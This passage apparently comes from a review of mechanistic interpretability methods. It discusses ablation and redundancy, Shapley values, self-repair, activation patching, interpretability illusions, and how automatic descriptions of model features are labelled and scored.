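One way to detect a backup is to remove it along with the original. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, did this in mice that had to remember a movement for a short time before making it. During the delay, neurons in both hemispheres of the premotor cortex carry activity that predicts the coming movement. Hu and colleagues use the experiment to distinguish three possibilities:

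- Each hemisphere maintains its own plan. Activity lost from one side should then stay lost.
- The two hemispheres depend on each other. Silencing one should then derail the other.
- Either hemisphere can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Activity lost from one side should then return, unless both sides lose it.

When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the end of the delay. Cutting the main connection between the hemispheres showed that each could maintain the plan alone. These results support the third possibility. Silencing one hemisphere and measuring only the animal's behaviour could not have established it.

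### Sharing credit between two parts

The artificial version of this case is the network whose output is 1 if either of two copied bits is 1. Suppose its performance is 1 when the output is right and 0 when it is wrong. It helps to compare it with a network that needs both parts:

| Parts left intact | Performance if either part suffices | Performance if both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
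| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

If either part A or part B is enough to produce a behavior, removing just one has no effect, but removing both eliminates the behavior. Someone who removed one part at a time would conclude that the network uses neither.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives each part a share of the credit. Start with every part removed and restore them one at a time, noting how much each one adds to performance. Then average over all possible orders. If A comes back first, it adds 1 and B adds 0. If B comes back first, it adds 1 and A adds 0. Each part therefore gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. For a network with n parts, the share of part i is

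φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the performance when only the parts in the set S are intact, |S| is the number of parts in S, and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in S are restored before i. The shares add up to the intact network's performance minus its performance with every part removed. A part that makes no difference in any combination gets a share of zero.

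The Shapley value thus corrects the mistake of removing one part at a time, but it hides something that the single removals show. In the network that needs both parts, whichever part comes back second adds 1, so each again gets 1/2. Two backups and two indispensable parts receive the same score. The quantity

v(A and B) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

tells them apart. It is −1 when either part suffices and +1 when both are needed. A report that gives only Shapley values can't show whether a part is redundant.

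### Lesioning many parts at once

Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network that played the arcade game Space Invaders with an average score of 337, compared with 148 for random play. The network was small enough for them to compare the effects of silencing every neuron and cutting every connection, one at a time. Silencing neuron 0 had almost no effect, but cutting the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection.

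This looks paradoxical, because silencing the neuron also disables that connection. Another connection probably brings a disruptive signal into neuron 0. Removing only the self-connection lets that signal do harm, but silencing the whole neuron disables both connections. When the researchers estimated Shapley values from a large sample of combined lesions, neuron 0 ranked as the most important, and the neuron that sends the disruptive signal got a negative value.

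The single lesions are as valid as the Shapley ranking, but they measure something different. A single lesion measures what the intact network loses without a neuron, and the network plays about as well without neuron 0. The neuron's high Shapley value measures what it can contribute, averaged over networks with many other parts missing, most of which nobody would ever run.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues applied the method to larger systems, including the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each of its 32 layers has eight interchangeable MLPs, called experts, and a router that decides which of them process each token. The 256 experts can be combined in about 10⁷⁷ ways, so they estimated the Shapley values from a sample. They ranked the experts by their contribution to simple arithmetic, then tested the model on school maths problems, of which it normally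 solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by only 14%. Removing one of the highest-ranked experts lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

Dixit and colleagues suggest that many of the low-ranked experts are redundant, or that the model redistributes their work. Either is possible, since the router can only send tokens to the experts that remain. But some of these experts may contribute little to maths. One of them seems to have been a slight hindrance, because removing it raised accuracy a little.

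Removing complementary sets of parts can narrow down the explanations for a null result, as a smaller experiment by Dixit and colleagues shows. They trained networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the 160 lowest-ranked neurons had no effect. That result alone would be compatible with the 160 being a complete backup for the other 40. But removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to chance, so the 160 could not do the task by themselves. In networks trained without the penalty, accuracy was still 50% after the top 40 were removed. What can be inferred from a null result therefore depends on how training distributed the task across neurons.

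Lesioning several parts at once has practical limits. Testing all 32,640 pairs of experts in Mixtral might be barely feasible, but an expert with two independent backups would still appear unused. Detecting its role would require lesioning three experts at once, and there are 2.8 million groups of three. Heavy damage from a large combined lesion is also weak evidence that its parts were backing each other up, unless lesioning random sets of the same size does much less damage.

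### Self-repair in language models

Two redundant parts may both be active in the intact network. In language models, a later part may also change what it does when an earlier one is removed. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind removed attention layers from a language model and found that another layer partly made up for the loss. They called this the Hydra effect, and found it even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and so encourages backups. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study of single attention heads by Rushing and Nanda for the finding that the amount of self-repair varies between inputs.

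To measure self-repair, researchers compare a head's direct contribution to the right answer's score with how much the score drops when they remove the head. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score by writing to the final vector, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5. The rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. This requires no learning, because the later parts apply the same weights to a different input.

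Some of the repair comes from the rescaling of the final vector and doesn't require a later part to respond. Suppose this vector is (4, 3), which has length 5, and the score is its first entry after rescaling to length 1. The score is then 4/5 = 0.8. If a head contributed (2, 1), removing it leaves (2, 2). If the scaling stayed the same, the score would halve to 0.4. But the new vector is only 2.83 long, so the score is 2/2.83 = 0.71. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the self-repair they saw to this rescaling. Another part came from neurons that normally reduce the leading answer's score and reduce it less when that score is lower.

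Self-repair varies between inputs, so a small average effect can hide prompts on which removing the part has a large effect. A researcher who suspects self-repair can hold the later parts at their values from the intact run and check whether performance drops. If it does, the removed part was contributing to the answer, even though the model could compensate for its removal.

Calling a head a "backup" requires separate evidence. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, calls head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small a backup head because patching in its activity from a correct run pushed the model away from the right answer. This shows that the head works against the right answer in this setting, but a backup head should begin to help, or help more, when the main heads are missing. Wang and colleagues, who first mapped this circuit in 2022, classed it as a "negative" head and identified other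 heads as the backups.

### Fifteen features removed, 98% still correct

Munigety's main experiment used the same model and prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". A sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features, trained on activations at the end of such prompts, had at least one feature for each of 16 names. The Mary feature was strongly active when Mary was the right answer and much less active when she was the other person in the sentence.

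The model's preference for the right name is the difference between its scores (logits) for the two names. Removing one of these features lowered that preference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where that name was the answer, and hardly at all on others. Removing fifteen features together lowered the average preference from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still got 98.4% of prompts right. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary, because the network has redundant pathways.

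The 98.4% accuracy is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems. A score difference of 3.71 makes the right name about 41 times as probable as the wrong one, and a difference of 3.33 still makes it 28 times as probable, so accuracy can't measure a loss of that size. Accuracy was also 98.4% when only one feature was removed, which would fit one error in 64 prompts. The ten most selective of the fifteen features belonged to ten different names, so a typical prompt lost only one or two features that marked its answer. Together the fifteen accounted for 30.7% of the variation in the activation, compared with 99.7% for the whole autoencoder. The answer may have survived in the remaining features at the same place, which would mean that the removal was incomplete, not that the model had a second pathway.

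The effects also depended on the wording. Munigety rephrased the prompts as "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". The features were nearly as active as before, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the Sid feature, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A researcher who had tested only the new wording might have dismissed the Sid feature as unused, even though removing it had a clear effect with the original wording.

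Munigety also reports that the more selective features had smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56 across ten features. With so few features, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The individual measurements are also unstable. Removing the Sid feature had an effect of 0.34 in this comparison, less than half its effect in the test of the original wording. The result fits the earlier evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, but adds little to it.

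### Single units and a shared direction

A null result for one unit may not apply to the information that the unit carries. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, trained a 12-layer language model in which part of each MLP consists of units with a built-in logical form. A pair of these units computes two values A and B, each between 0 and 1, and outputs

A × B ("A and B")  and  A × (1 − B) ("A but not B")

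The clearest example is a unit in the first layer that separated common function words and punctuation from content words. Removing its output, or flipping its B value, changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats, or about 0.1% in the probability of the next token. Oskin then projected the direction for function versus content words out of the first layer's output. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size, and the damage was greater at function words than elsewhere. Removing the direction for a unit that tracked sentence boundaries did 228 times as much damage as removing a random one.

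Whole layers showed a similar pattern. Removing the logical units from any one of the later layers did little harm, but removing them from every layer raised the error by 5.16 nats, well above the roughly 3.5 nats obtained by adding up the single-layer increases. We would expect such a surplus if the layers can stand in for one another. However, removing the same number of ordinary units from every layer raised the error by 4.63 nats, so much of the damage was not specific to the logical units.

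Oskin infers that the single units are redundant, not irrelevant, and that researchers should remove directions instead of units. The experiment supports the second point better than the first. Removing a direction removes the information written along it by every unit, as well as any already in the layer's input. The large effect shows that the model uses this information, but not that the particular unit contributes to it, because a unit could track function words perfectly and still write too little to matter. To tell whether the unit is redundant or irrelevant, one would first remove the other sources of the information and then the unit. Removing the unit should now do damage if it is redundant, and still have no effect if it is irrelevant.

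## Testing what a part does by moving its activity

An ablation that damages behaviour shows that the part matters, but ablating parts that perform very different operations can cause the same damage. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and zeroing one of its units makes nearly every answer wrong. The unit might hold the sum of the first two numbers, the first number alone, or a constant that the output step uses.

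In Hu and colleagues' terms, the ablation shows the unit's causal relevance but not its causal role. They also ask about organisation, meaning how the roles of different parts depend on one another. For example, a unit that holds a partial sum might pass it to another unit or send it straight to the output. Researchers can learn more about a part's role by giving it the activity it had on another input, because different roles then lead to different answers.

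### Patching and interchange interventions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate patching with a model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one part, such as an attention head.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activation with the stored one.
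3. Let the later layers compute from there, and see whether the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If the model answers "Paris" after the patch, the part's activity was sufficient to change the answer in this setting. That activity could have carried the landmark's identity or its city, or it could just have made the word "Paris" more likely. Patching the same activation into "The Colosseum was completed in" would help distinguish these possibilities.

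An interchange intervention is a patch whose result researchers predict from a proposed algorithm. The Stanford AI Lab explains it with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The proposed algorithm computes S = a + b, keeps c separate, and then outputs S + c. On [1, 3, 5], S is 4 and the output is 9. On [4, 5, 6], S is 9 and the output is 15. Replacing the 4 with the 9 during the run on [1, 3, 5] should therefore give 9 + 5 = 14.

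The researcher then picks the unit that might hold S, records its activation on [4, 5, 6] and inserts it while the network processes [1, 3, 5]. Other roles for the unit would lead to other outputs:

| What the unit holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| a only | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

An ablation scored by accuracy would not distinguish the first three cases, since the network would usually be wrong in all of them. A single swap may not either. If the stored activation came from [4, 3, 6], a unit holding a + b and a unit holding only a would both give 12. The researcher has to choose input pairs for which the competing roles would produce different outputs.

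Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. If every variable in the algorithm has a counterpart in the network and the outputs always match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This standard is stricter than getting the right answers, because a network can add perfectly without computing a + b as an intermediate step.

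In language models, a variable is more likely to lie along a direction than in a single unit. To patch only the component along a direction v of length 1, researchers compute

h′ = h + ((h_source − h)·v) v

and leave the rest of the activation h alone. They often find v by distributed alignment search. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes it in a study of Llama, the search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts one or more directions until swapping along them produces the algorithm's outputs.

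### Four tests of the same attention heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether attention heads that pass the usual tests also carry an operation from one prompt to another. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all trained to follow instructions. The prompts covered five kinds of simple computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, number properties such as being odd or even, the order of dates, and adding hours to a clock time or subtracting them. Factual questions served as a control. Each kind had 25 prompts.

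Quirke ablated each head by zeroing it at every token, and measured the damage as the drop in the log-probability of the right answer. A head's selectivity for one kind of prompt was the damage on that kind minus the largest damage on any other kind. Quirke then ablated the five most selective heads together for each combination of model and prompt type. The damage was selective in 13 of the 18 combinations, selective but spread more widely in two others, and not selective in three.

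Decoding accuracy did not distinguish the important heads from others. Simple probes on the five heads together identified the kind of prompt with 76% to 93% accuracy, and a single Llama head distinguished the types of question about numbers with 92% accuracy. But randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the kinds of prompt at least as well.

Quirke zeroed the heads again, then restored their original activity only at the prompt's tokens or only at the answer's, to show when each head's contribution matters. For head 12 in layer 23 of Qwen, restoring activity at the prompt tokens repaired 2% of the damage to arithmetic, and restoring it at the answer tokens repaired all of it. This head had looked selective for arithmetic, but when Qwen wrote out its answers, ablating the head spoiled 9.2% of the arithmetic answers and 10.0% of the answers in the worst-affected other group, so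 "arithmetic head" would be a misleading name for it.

In the last test, transfer, Quirke copied a head's activity from a source prompt into a closely matched target prompt that asked for a different operation. The source might ask what time it is three hours after five o'clock, and the target what time it is three hours before. If the head represents "add", copying its activity should push the model's answer from two o'clock towards eight o'clock.

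A patch could also raise the model's score for the source's answer by carrying over the source's general context. Quirke therefore used these controls: a source that asked for the same operation as the target in a different form, a source with the same answer but a different operation, and the target's own activity. Quirke counted a patch as transferring an operation only if it beat the matched controls and changed which answer the model ranked highest.

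Results on clock-time prompts in Qwen show why the controls are necessary. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, reducing its probability to about 15% of its original value. The largest loss on any other kind of prompt was 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head's activity at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer's tokens. Moving that head's activity from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, making that answer more than three times as probable.

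The patch evidently moved general information about the source prompt, so this result doesn't show that the head carries "add". When the source asked for the same operation as the target, the source's answer rose by 1.338 nats, more than when the operations differed. Answers in an impossible format also rose. Patching all five heads gave the same pattern, with a rise of 1.328 nats for a different operation and 1.600 for the same one. The head patched on its own is in the model's first layer, where it can only pass on information about individual words, so it was perhaps not the most likely place to find a chosen operation.

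In other cases, the patch had almost no effect or pushed the wrong way:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired at prompt tokens (%) | Change in source answer after transfer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, odd or even and similar | Layer 0, head 5 | 100 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | Layer 8, head 11 | 95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | Layer 6, head 4 | 104 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, order of dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 102 | +0.001 |

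Some of these heads probably had too little influence to pass. Zeroing the head in the first row lowered the log-probability of the right answer by only 0.118 nats, so moving its activity could hardly have reversed an answer. The Mistral head is a better test, because zeroing it lowered the log-probability by 0.453 nats and moving its activity still did almost nothing.

### What the failed transfers can show

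A failed transfer is informative only if the method would have detected the operation had it been there. To check this, Quirke used a function vector, which is an activation averaged over examples of a task. Adding this vector to a model can make it perform the task on a new prompt. In Qwen, it raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% on comparison prompts that did not specify what to do. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at zero.

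This considerably weakens the negative results, because the heads had to override an explicit request too. The target's own instruction was still available to the rest of the network, and even a state known to carry a task failed under that condition.

Quirke also trained a small two-layer transformer to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit. All three training runs learned the task perfectly, but only one developed a compact state that could override the requested operation. In that run, adding the direction for the other operation raised the share of answers that followed that operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. An override can therefore succeed in a toy network, though this state was in the vector that all the parts add to rather than in an attention head.

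A further experiment used nested problems such as (a + b) × c. A probe could easily read from Qwen whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. Quirke added the direction between the two and looked for the answer to the other problem. That answer appeared in none of 32 trials, whether the change was from addition to subtraction or the reverse, though the true rate could still be as high as 10.9%. The result was the same for problems such as (a + b) + c. For one of the two changes in the multiplication problem, however, the intervention barely affected the output, so that half of the result is weak evidence.

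Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, with fixed wording and no larger models. The tests covered attention heads, but an MLP, a direction in the running total or several heads acting together might carry an operation instead. Most of the head results also lack confidence intervals. Quirke concludes that ablation damage, decodability and repair do not imply transfer, but explicitly does not conclude that these models lack a transferable state. The clock-time case is enough to support Quirke's conclusion, but the wider set of failures is weaker evidence about how these models choose an operation.

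### Waking a pathway the network does not use

A successful patch can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that copies a number x to its output through three units:

h = (x, 0, x)  and  y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit passes x to the output. The first unit also varies with x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second unit is always zero, though changing it would affect the output.

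Patching the third unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch has turned variation in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, into activity in the second, which is normally zero. Anyone looking only at the output might conclude that the network carries x along v.

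Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the kind of Mary-and-John prompt that Munigety used, where the right answer is "Mary". The model solves it partly by tracking which of the two names came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this information, then patched between prompts that listed the names in opposite orders. A successful patch should shift the model's preference from "Mary" to "John". The table shows how much of the preference for the right name disappeared. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

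| What they patched | Inside the MLP of layer 8 (%) | Running total after layer 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Learned direction, minus its ignored part | 13.5 | 127.5 |

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 internal values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the internal activity don't affect the output. Removing the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of the effect. For the running total, some downstream component uses every direction, so the test instead removed the part that the three main heads for this task don't use. This hardly changed the effect.

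The most telling result is that replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the original preference. If the MLP normally supplied the order of the names, this should have worked at least as well as replacing one direction. Conceivably, the layer contains two signals that cancel out, and the single-direction patch isolates one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because they expect to find directions that have this effect when patched in nearly every MLP between two parts that communicate. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

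### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activity naturally varies along ignored directions, so even a genuine carrier will usually have an ignored part.

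They apply the check to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries x. After they remove the ignored part of its direction, patching from x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives only 1.8, so the check would reject the right answer. This figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at less than length 1. The patching formula requires length 1, and rescaling the direction to that length gives 5. However, the misleading direction also passes with rescaling and fails without it, so neither version of the check can separate the two directions in this toy network. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions can affect the MLP's output instead of one.

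Wu and colleagues also point out that the learned MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts contribute to this answer, so one part can matter without changing the answer on its own. The patch lowered the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1, which supports their argument. But an intervention that changes so few answers would not normally persuade anyone that it had located a variable.

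The reply is a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues patched facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the order of the names, patching in the running total after layer 8 changed about 70% of answers, and patching in the MLP changed 4%. The groups disagree about whether a direction that works only by activating an unusual route is an illusion or a real property of the network. It is a real property in the sense that the network does respond that way. But the patch's effect is not enough to show that the MLP supplies the order of the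 names in ordinary running, and the whole-activation result counts against that claim.

### More than one algorithm can fit

Even perfect interchange accuracy may not single out an algorithm. Suppose the adding network stores a, b and c in three separate units and adds them in one step, without forming a partial sum. Patching from [4, 5, 6] into [1, 3, 5] along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the units from (1, 3, 5) to (3.5, 5.5, 5). The output is then 14, the same as if an algorithm that starts with a + b had that sum replaced, and the two outputs match for every pair of inputs. Patching along (0, 1, 1)/√2 supports an algorithm that starts with b + c equally well.

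Restricting the match to single units would rule out both algorithms here, because swapping one unit gives 12, 11 or 10. But it would also miss a variable that a network spreads over several units. The result therefore depends on how much freedom the researcher allows in matching the algorithm to the network.

The test becomes meaningless if researchers can use any function they like to match activations to an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider methods that transform an activation with any reversible function, swap some of the resulting values and transform it back. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some such function makes the algorithm fit the network. The main conditions are that, at every layer, different inputs produce different activations and each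 possible output has an activation that produces it. Roughly, the function can then identify the inputs from their activations, work out the algorithm's answer and choose an activation that produces it. The function thus performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as an overly flexible probe can learn a task by itself.

The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and reached 100% interchange accuracy. The match failed when they trained the matching function on one set of names and tested it on another. Testing on new material and repeating the search on an untrained network are therefore useful safeguards. Linear matches improved during training roughly as the model did, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

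This is a reason to prefer linear matching, and Geiger and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. But small networks trained for particular tasks sometimes use nonlinear codes, so a linear search can miss a real variable.

Linear matching can also find variables that the network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a grammatical rule under which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" a plural one. Pythia-1b does not follow this rule, yet they found a linear match, with only slightly more freedom than a rotation, through which the subject's gender strongly influenced the verb's number. The match joined a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects to an unrelated direction that changes the verb. Unlike in the toy network of Makelov and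 colleagues, both directions can have ordinary uses in the model.

The same thing happened with an addition algorithm that, unlike that rule, is a plausible explanation of the model. The algorithm computes a carry from the last digits and adds it to the tens. For 27 + 64, replacing the carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a linear match in Llama-3.1-8B that produced such changes. Removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that other parts might have compensated, but the small drop gives little reason to think that the model normally relies on those dimensions for the carry.

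They then moved activations around the plane of those two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. Ordinary prompts with and without a carry all lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when they pushed activations out of that region, perpendicular to the direction in which the two kinds of prompt differed. For real subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Llama may still compute a carry somewhere, perhaps in a nonlinear form, but they did not find it with this match.

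## Labels that say what algorithmic job a part does

Researchers tend to name the parts they study, and names such as "carry detector" or "name mover" suggest a job. A role annotation is a label stating which step of an algorithm a part appears to carry out. Many published labels are of other kinds and need different evidence:

| Kind of label | What it describes | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
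| Trigger | The inputs on which the part is active | "Active on plural nouns" | Recordings on varied inputs |
| Effect | What changes downstream when the part's activity changes | "Makes plural verbs more likely" | Interventions, or the later weights |
| Role | The step of an algorithm that the part performs | "Copies the subject's number to the verb's position" | Interventions for which rival roles predict different results |

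For the Pythia feature 4:mlp:961, the trigger label ("active when the nearer noun is plural") and the effect label ("promotes plural verbs") are both correct, but the role label "makes verbs agree with their subjects" would be wrong for a prompt like "The man that the dog sees".

Parts with the same label can also have opposite effects. "Function-vector heads" are attention heads that respond to the task a model must infer from examples in its prompt. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) changed the rule that the examples demonstrated and found that some of these heads support the right answer while others work against it.

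*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* distinguishes the claim that head 9.9 belongs to GPT-2 small's circuit for Mary-and-John prompts from the claim that it is a "name mover". Ablation can support the first claim. According to the guide, the second requires weights that match the supposed function and evidence that the head doesn't perform this function on other kinds of input. The last requirement seems too strict, since a head that moves names in every kind of sentence is still a name mover.

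### One attention head, two labels

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, studied a small model that can complete a Python function's documentation. Suppose a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", in that order. Its documentation describes them one per line, each after the word "param", and has covered "load" and "size". After the third "param", the model should predict "files". The model gets such prompts right about 75% of the time.

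Now suppose an attention head in the last layer attends to "files" in the function's definition and copies it to the end of the prompt. Two labels fit this observation:

- **Binds a variable.** The head uses the match between "size" in the documentation and "size" in the definition to find the argument that comes next.
- **Copies from a fixed position.** On the third line of documentation, the head copies the third argument.

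Ablating the head would damage the answer under either label. One can tell the labels apart by adding an argument to the front of the definition, giving "extra", "load", "size", "files", "last". The third argument is now "size", but "files" still follows "size".

Heimersheim and Janiak used prompts with added arguments for this reason. The model chose the argument that followed the previous one in 56% of cases, well above chance. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 attended about twice as much to that argument as to the others. Patching in their outputs from runs with a different preceding argument reduced the model's preference for the right answer. These heads therefore can't only be copying from a fixed position. But the researchers believe the model also uses the line number to some extent, which may be one reason it did worse on the altered prompts.

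The label "binds a variable" might still overstate what heads 3.0 and 3.6 do. What they copy depends on information about the preceding argument that other heads supply, so several heads together would be doing any binding. Heimersheim and Janiak chose the more modest name "argument mover heads".

Another head in the same model, 1.4, needed two labels. The researchers tested it on short prompts in which the same token appeared before and after three random words. When that token was "param", the head mostly attended to the first random word, as would an "induction head", which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. When the token was a comma, the head attended to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the start of the prompt, which the researchers interpret as being inactive. A single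 role label for this head would be wrong on some inputs, even within the docstring task.

Larger models can also mix the two ways of finding an answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. They then patched in the last token's activation from a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", which asked what Ann loves. The answer depends on what the patched activation carries:

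| Information carried over | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair asked about (second) | Jam |
| The name asked about (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

Earlier studies had mostly supported retrieval by position, but the evidence was strongest for lists of two or three items. With 20 items, Gemma-2-2B relied on position near the start and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and the name and the pointer mattered more. A formal model that combined position, name and pointer predicted next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. The answer "pie" is ambiguous in this design, because the patch could have carried over the second prompt's finished answer instead of a pointer. The researchers ran a further experiment to distinguish the two.

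### How researchers make labels

Heimersheim and Janiak made their labels by hand. They replaced selected argument names with random words, traced which attention heads passed on the change, and checked where those heads attended. The method is slow, and its results depend on which rival algorithms the researchers think of.

A quicker method is to label heads by applying rules to their attention patterns. For example, a head that mostly attends to the previous token becomes a "previous-token head". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labelled heads this way and tested how stable the labels were. Halving or doubling the rules' thresholds changed between 7% and 35% of the labels. With the thresholds fixed, labels agreed for 77% to 87% of heads across different draws of the data. Such labels describe where a head attends, but don't establish what information it moves or whether later parts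 use it.

Researchers usually start labeling a feature by looking at its top-activating examples. A sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, so they often use a language model to read the examples and write the descriptions. In more recent systems, the language model is an agent that chooses its own experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one that could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts. It averaged about 14 tool calls for each part, yet it matched published labels about as well as a language model that was given a fixed set of results and answered once.

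Labels can also come from grouping features in an attribution graph, which maps how a model arrived at one output. Its nodes are input tokens, active features and possible outputs, and its arrows show estimates of how much each node contributed to the next. A graph can contain hundreds or thousands of features, so researchers group those that seem to do similar things and give the groups names like "Texas", which is a trigger label, or "say Austin", which implies an effect.

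### Scoring automatic descriptions

There are three common ways to score a description of a feature:

- **Detection.** A language model reads the description and some passages, and judges which passages activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing.** The model sees passages with certain tokens highlighted, and judges whether those are the tokens on which the feature was active.
- **Simulation.** The model predicts how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activity.

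None of these scores depends on how the feature affects the network's output. If someone cut every connection leading out of a unit, its activity on each input and the score of its description would stay the same, even though the unit would no longer affect anything. A high score is therefore evidence for a trigger label, but not for an effect or role label.

A high score is evidence about a feature's activity, but it doesn't show that the network learned the feature. Features from a large network with random weights can score about as well as those from the trained one. Scores fell close to chance, though, when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This makes sense because a network with random weights still responds consistently to a token whose vector stays the same. A feature that responds to one token is easy to describe, and an accurate description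 scores well whether or not training produced the feature.

The scores can also penalise descriptions of effects. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined 50 Gemma-2-2B features described by Delphi, a widely used labelling tool, and judged 19 of the descriptions inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, three were unclear or too long, and two were factually wrong. The other seven described the text that activated the feature, although its effect on the next token would have explained it better.

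Parkhamchuk and Payne then asked interpretability researchers to describe features with the help of interventions. On 27 features, the researchers' descriptions averaged 58.0% on detection, compared with 85.1% for Delphi's. One researcher described a feature as anticipating a next word related to applications, and that description scored 55%. Delphi's description of the same feature, which covered the input text, scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne had also built an agent that could test a feature's effects by changing its activity, but the agent rarely did so because the results didn't improve its score.

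Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the researchers' descriptions better, but they judged this by criteria they had written themselves, and a low score can also mean that a description is hard to apply. For another feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%, while a researcher's longer description, which added "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that many features have no clean one-sentence description, though they call their evidence for this weak. The results more convincingly show that optimising the score can lead away from describing a feature's effects.

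### A benchmark with known roles

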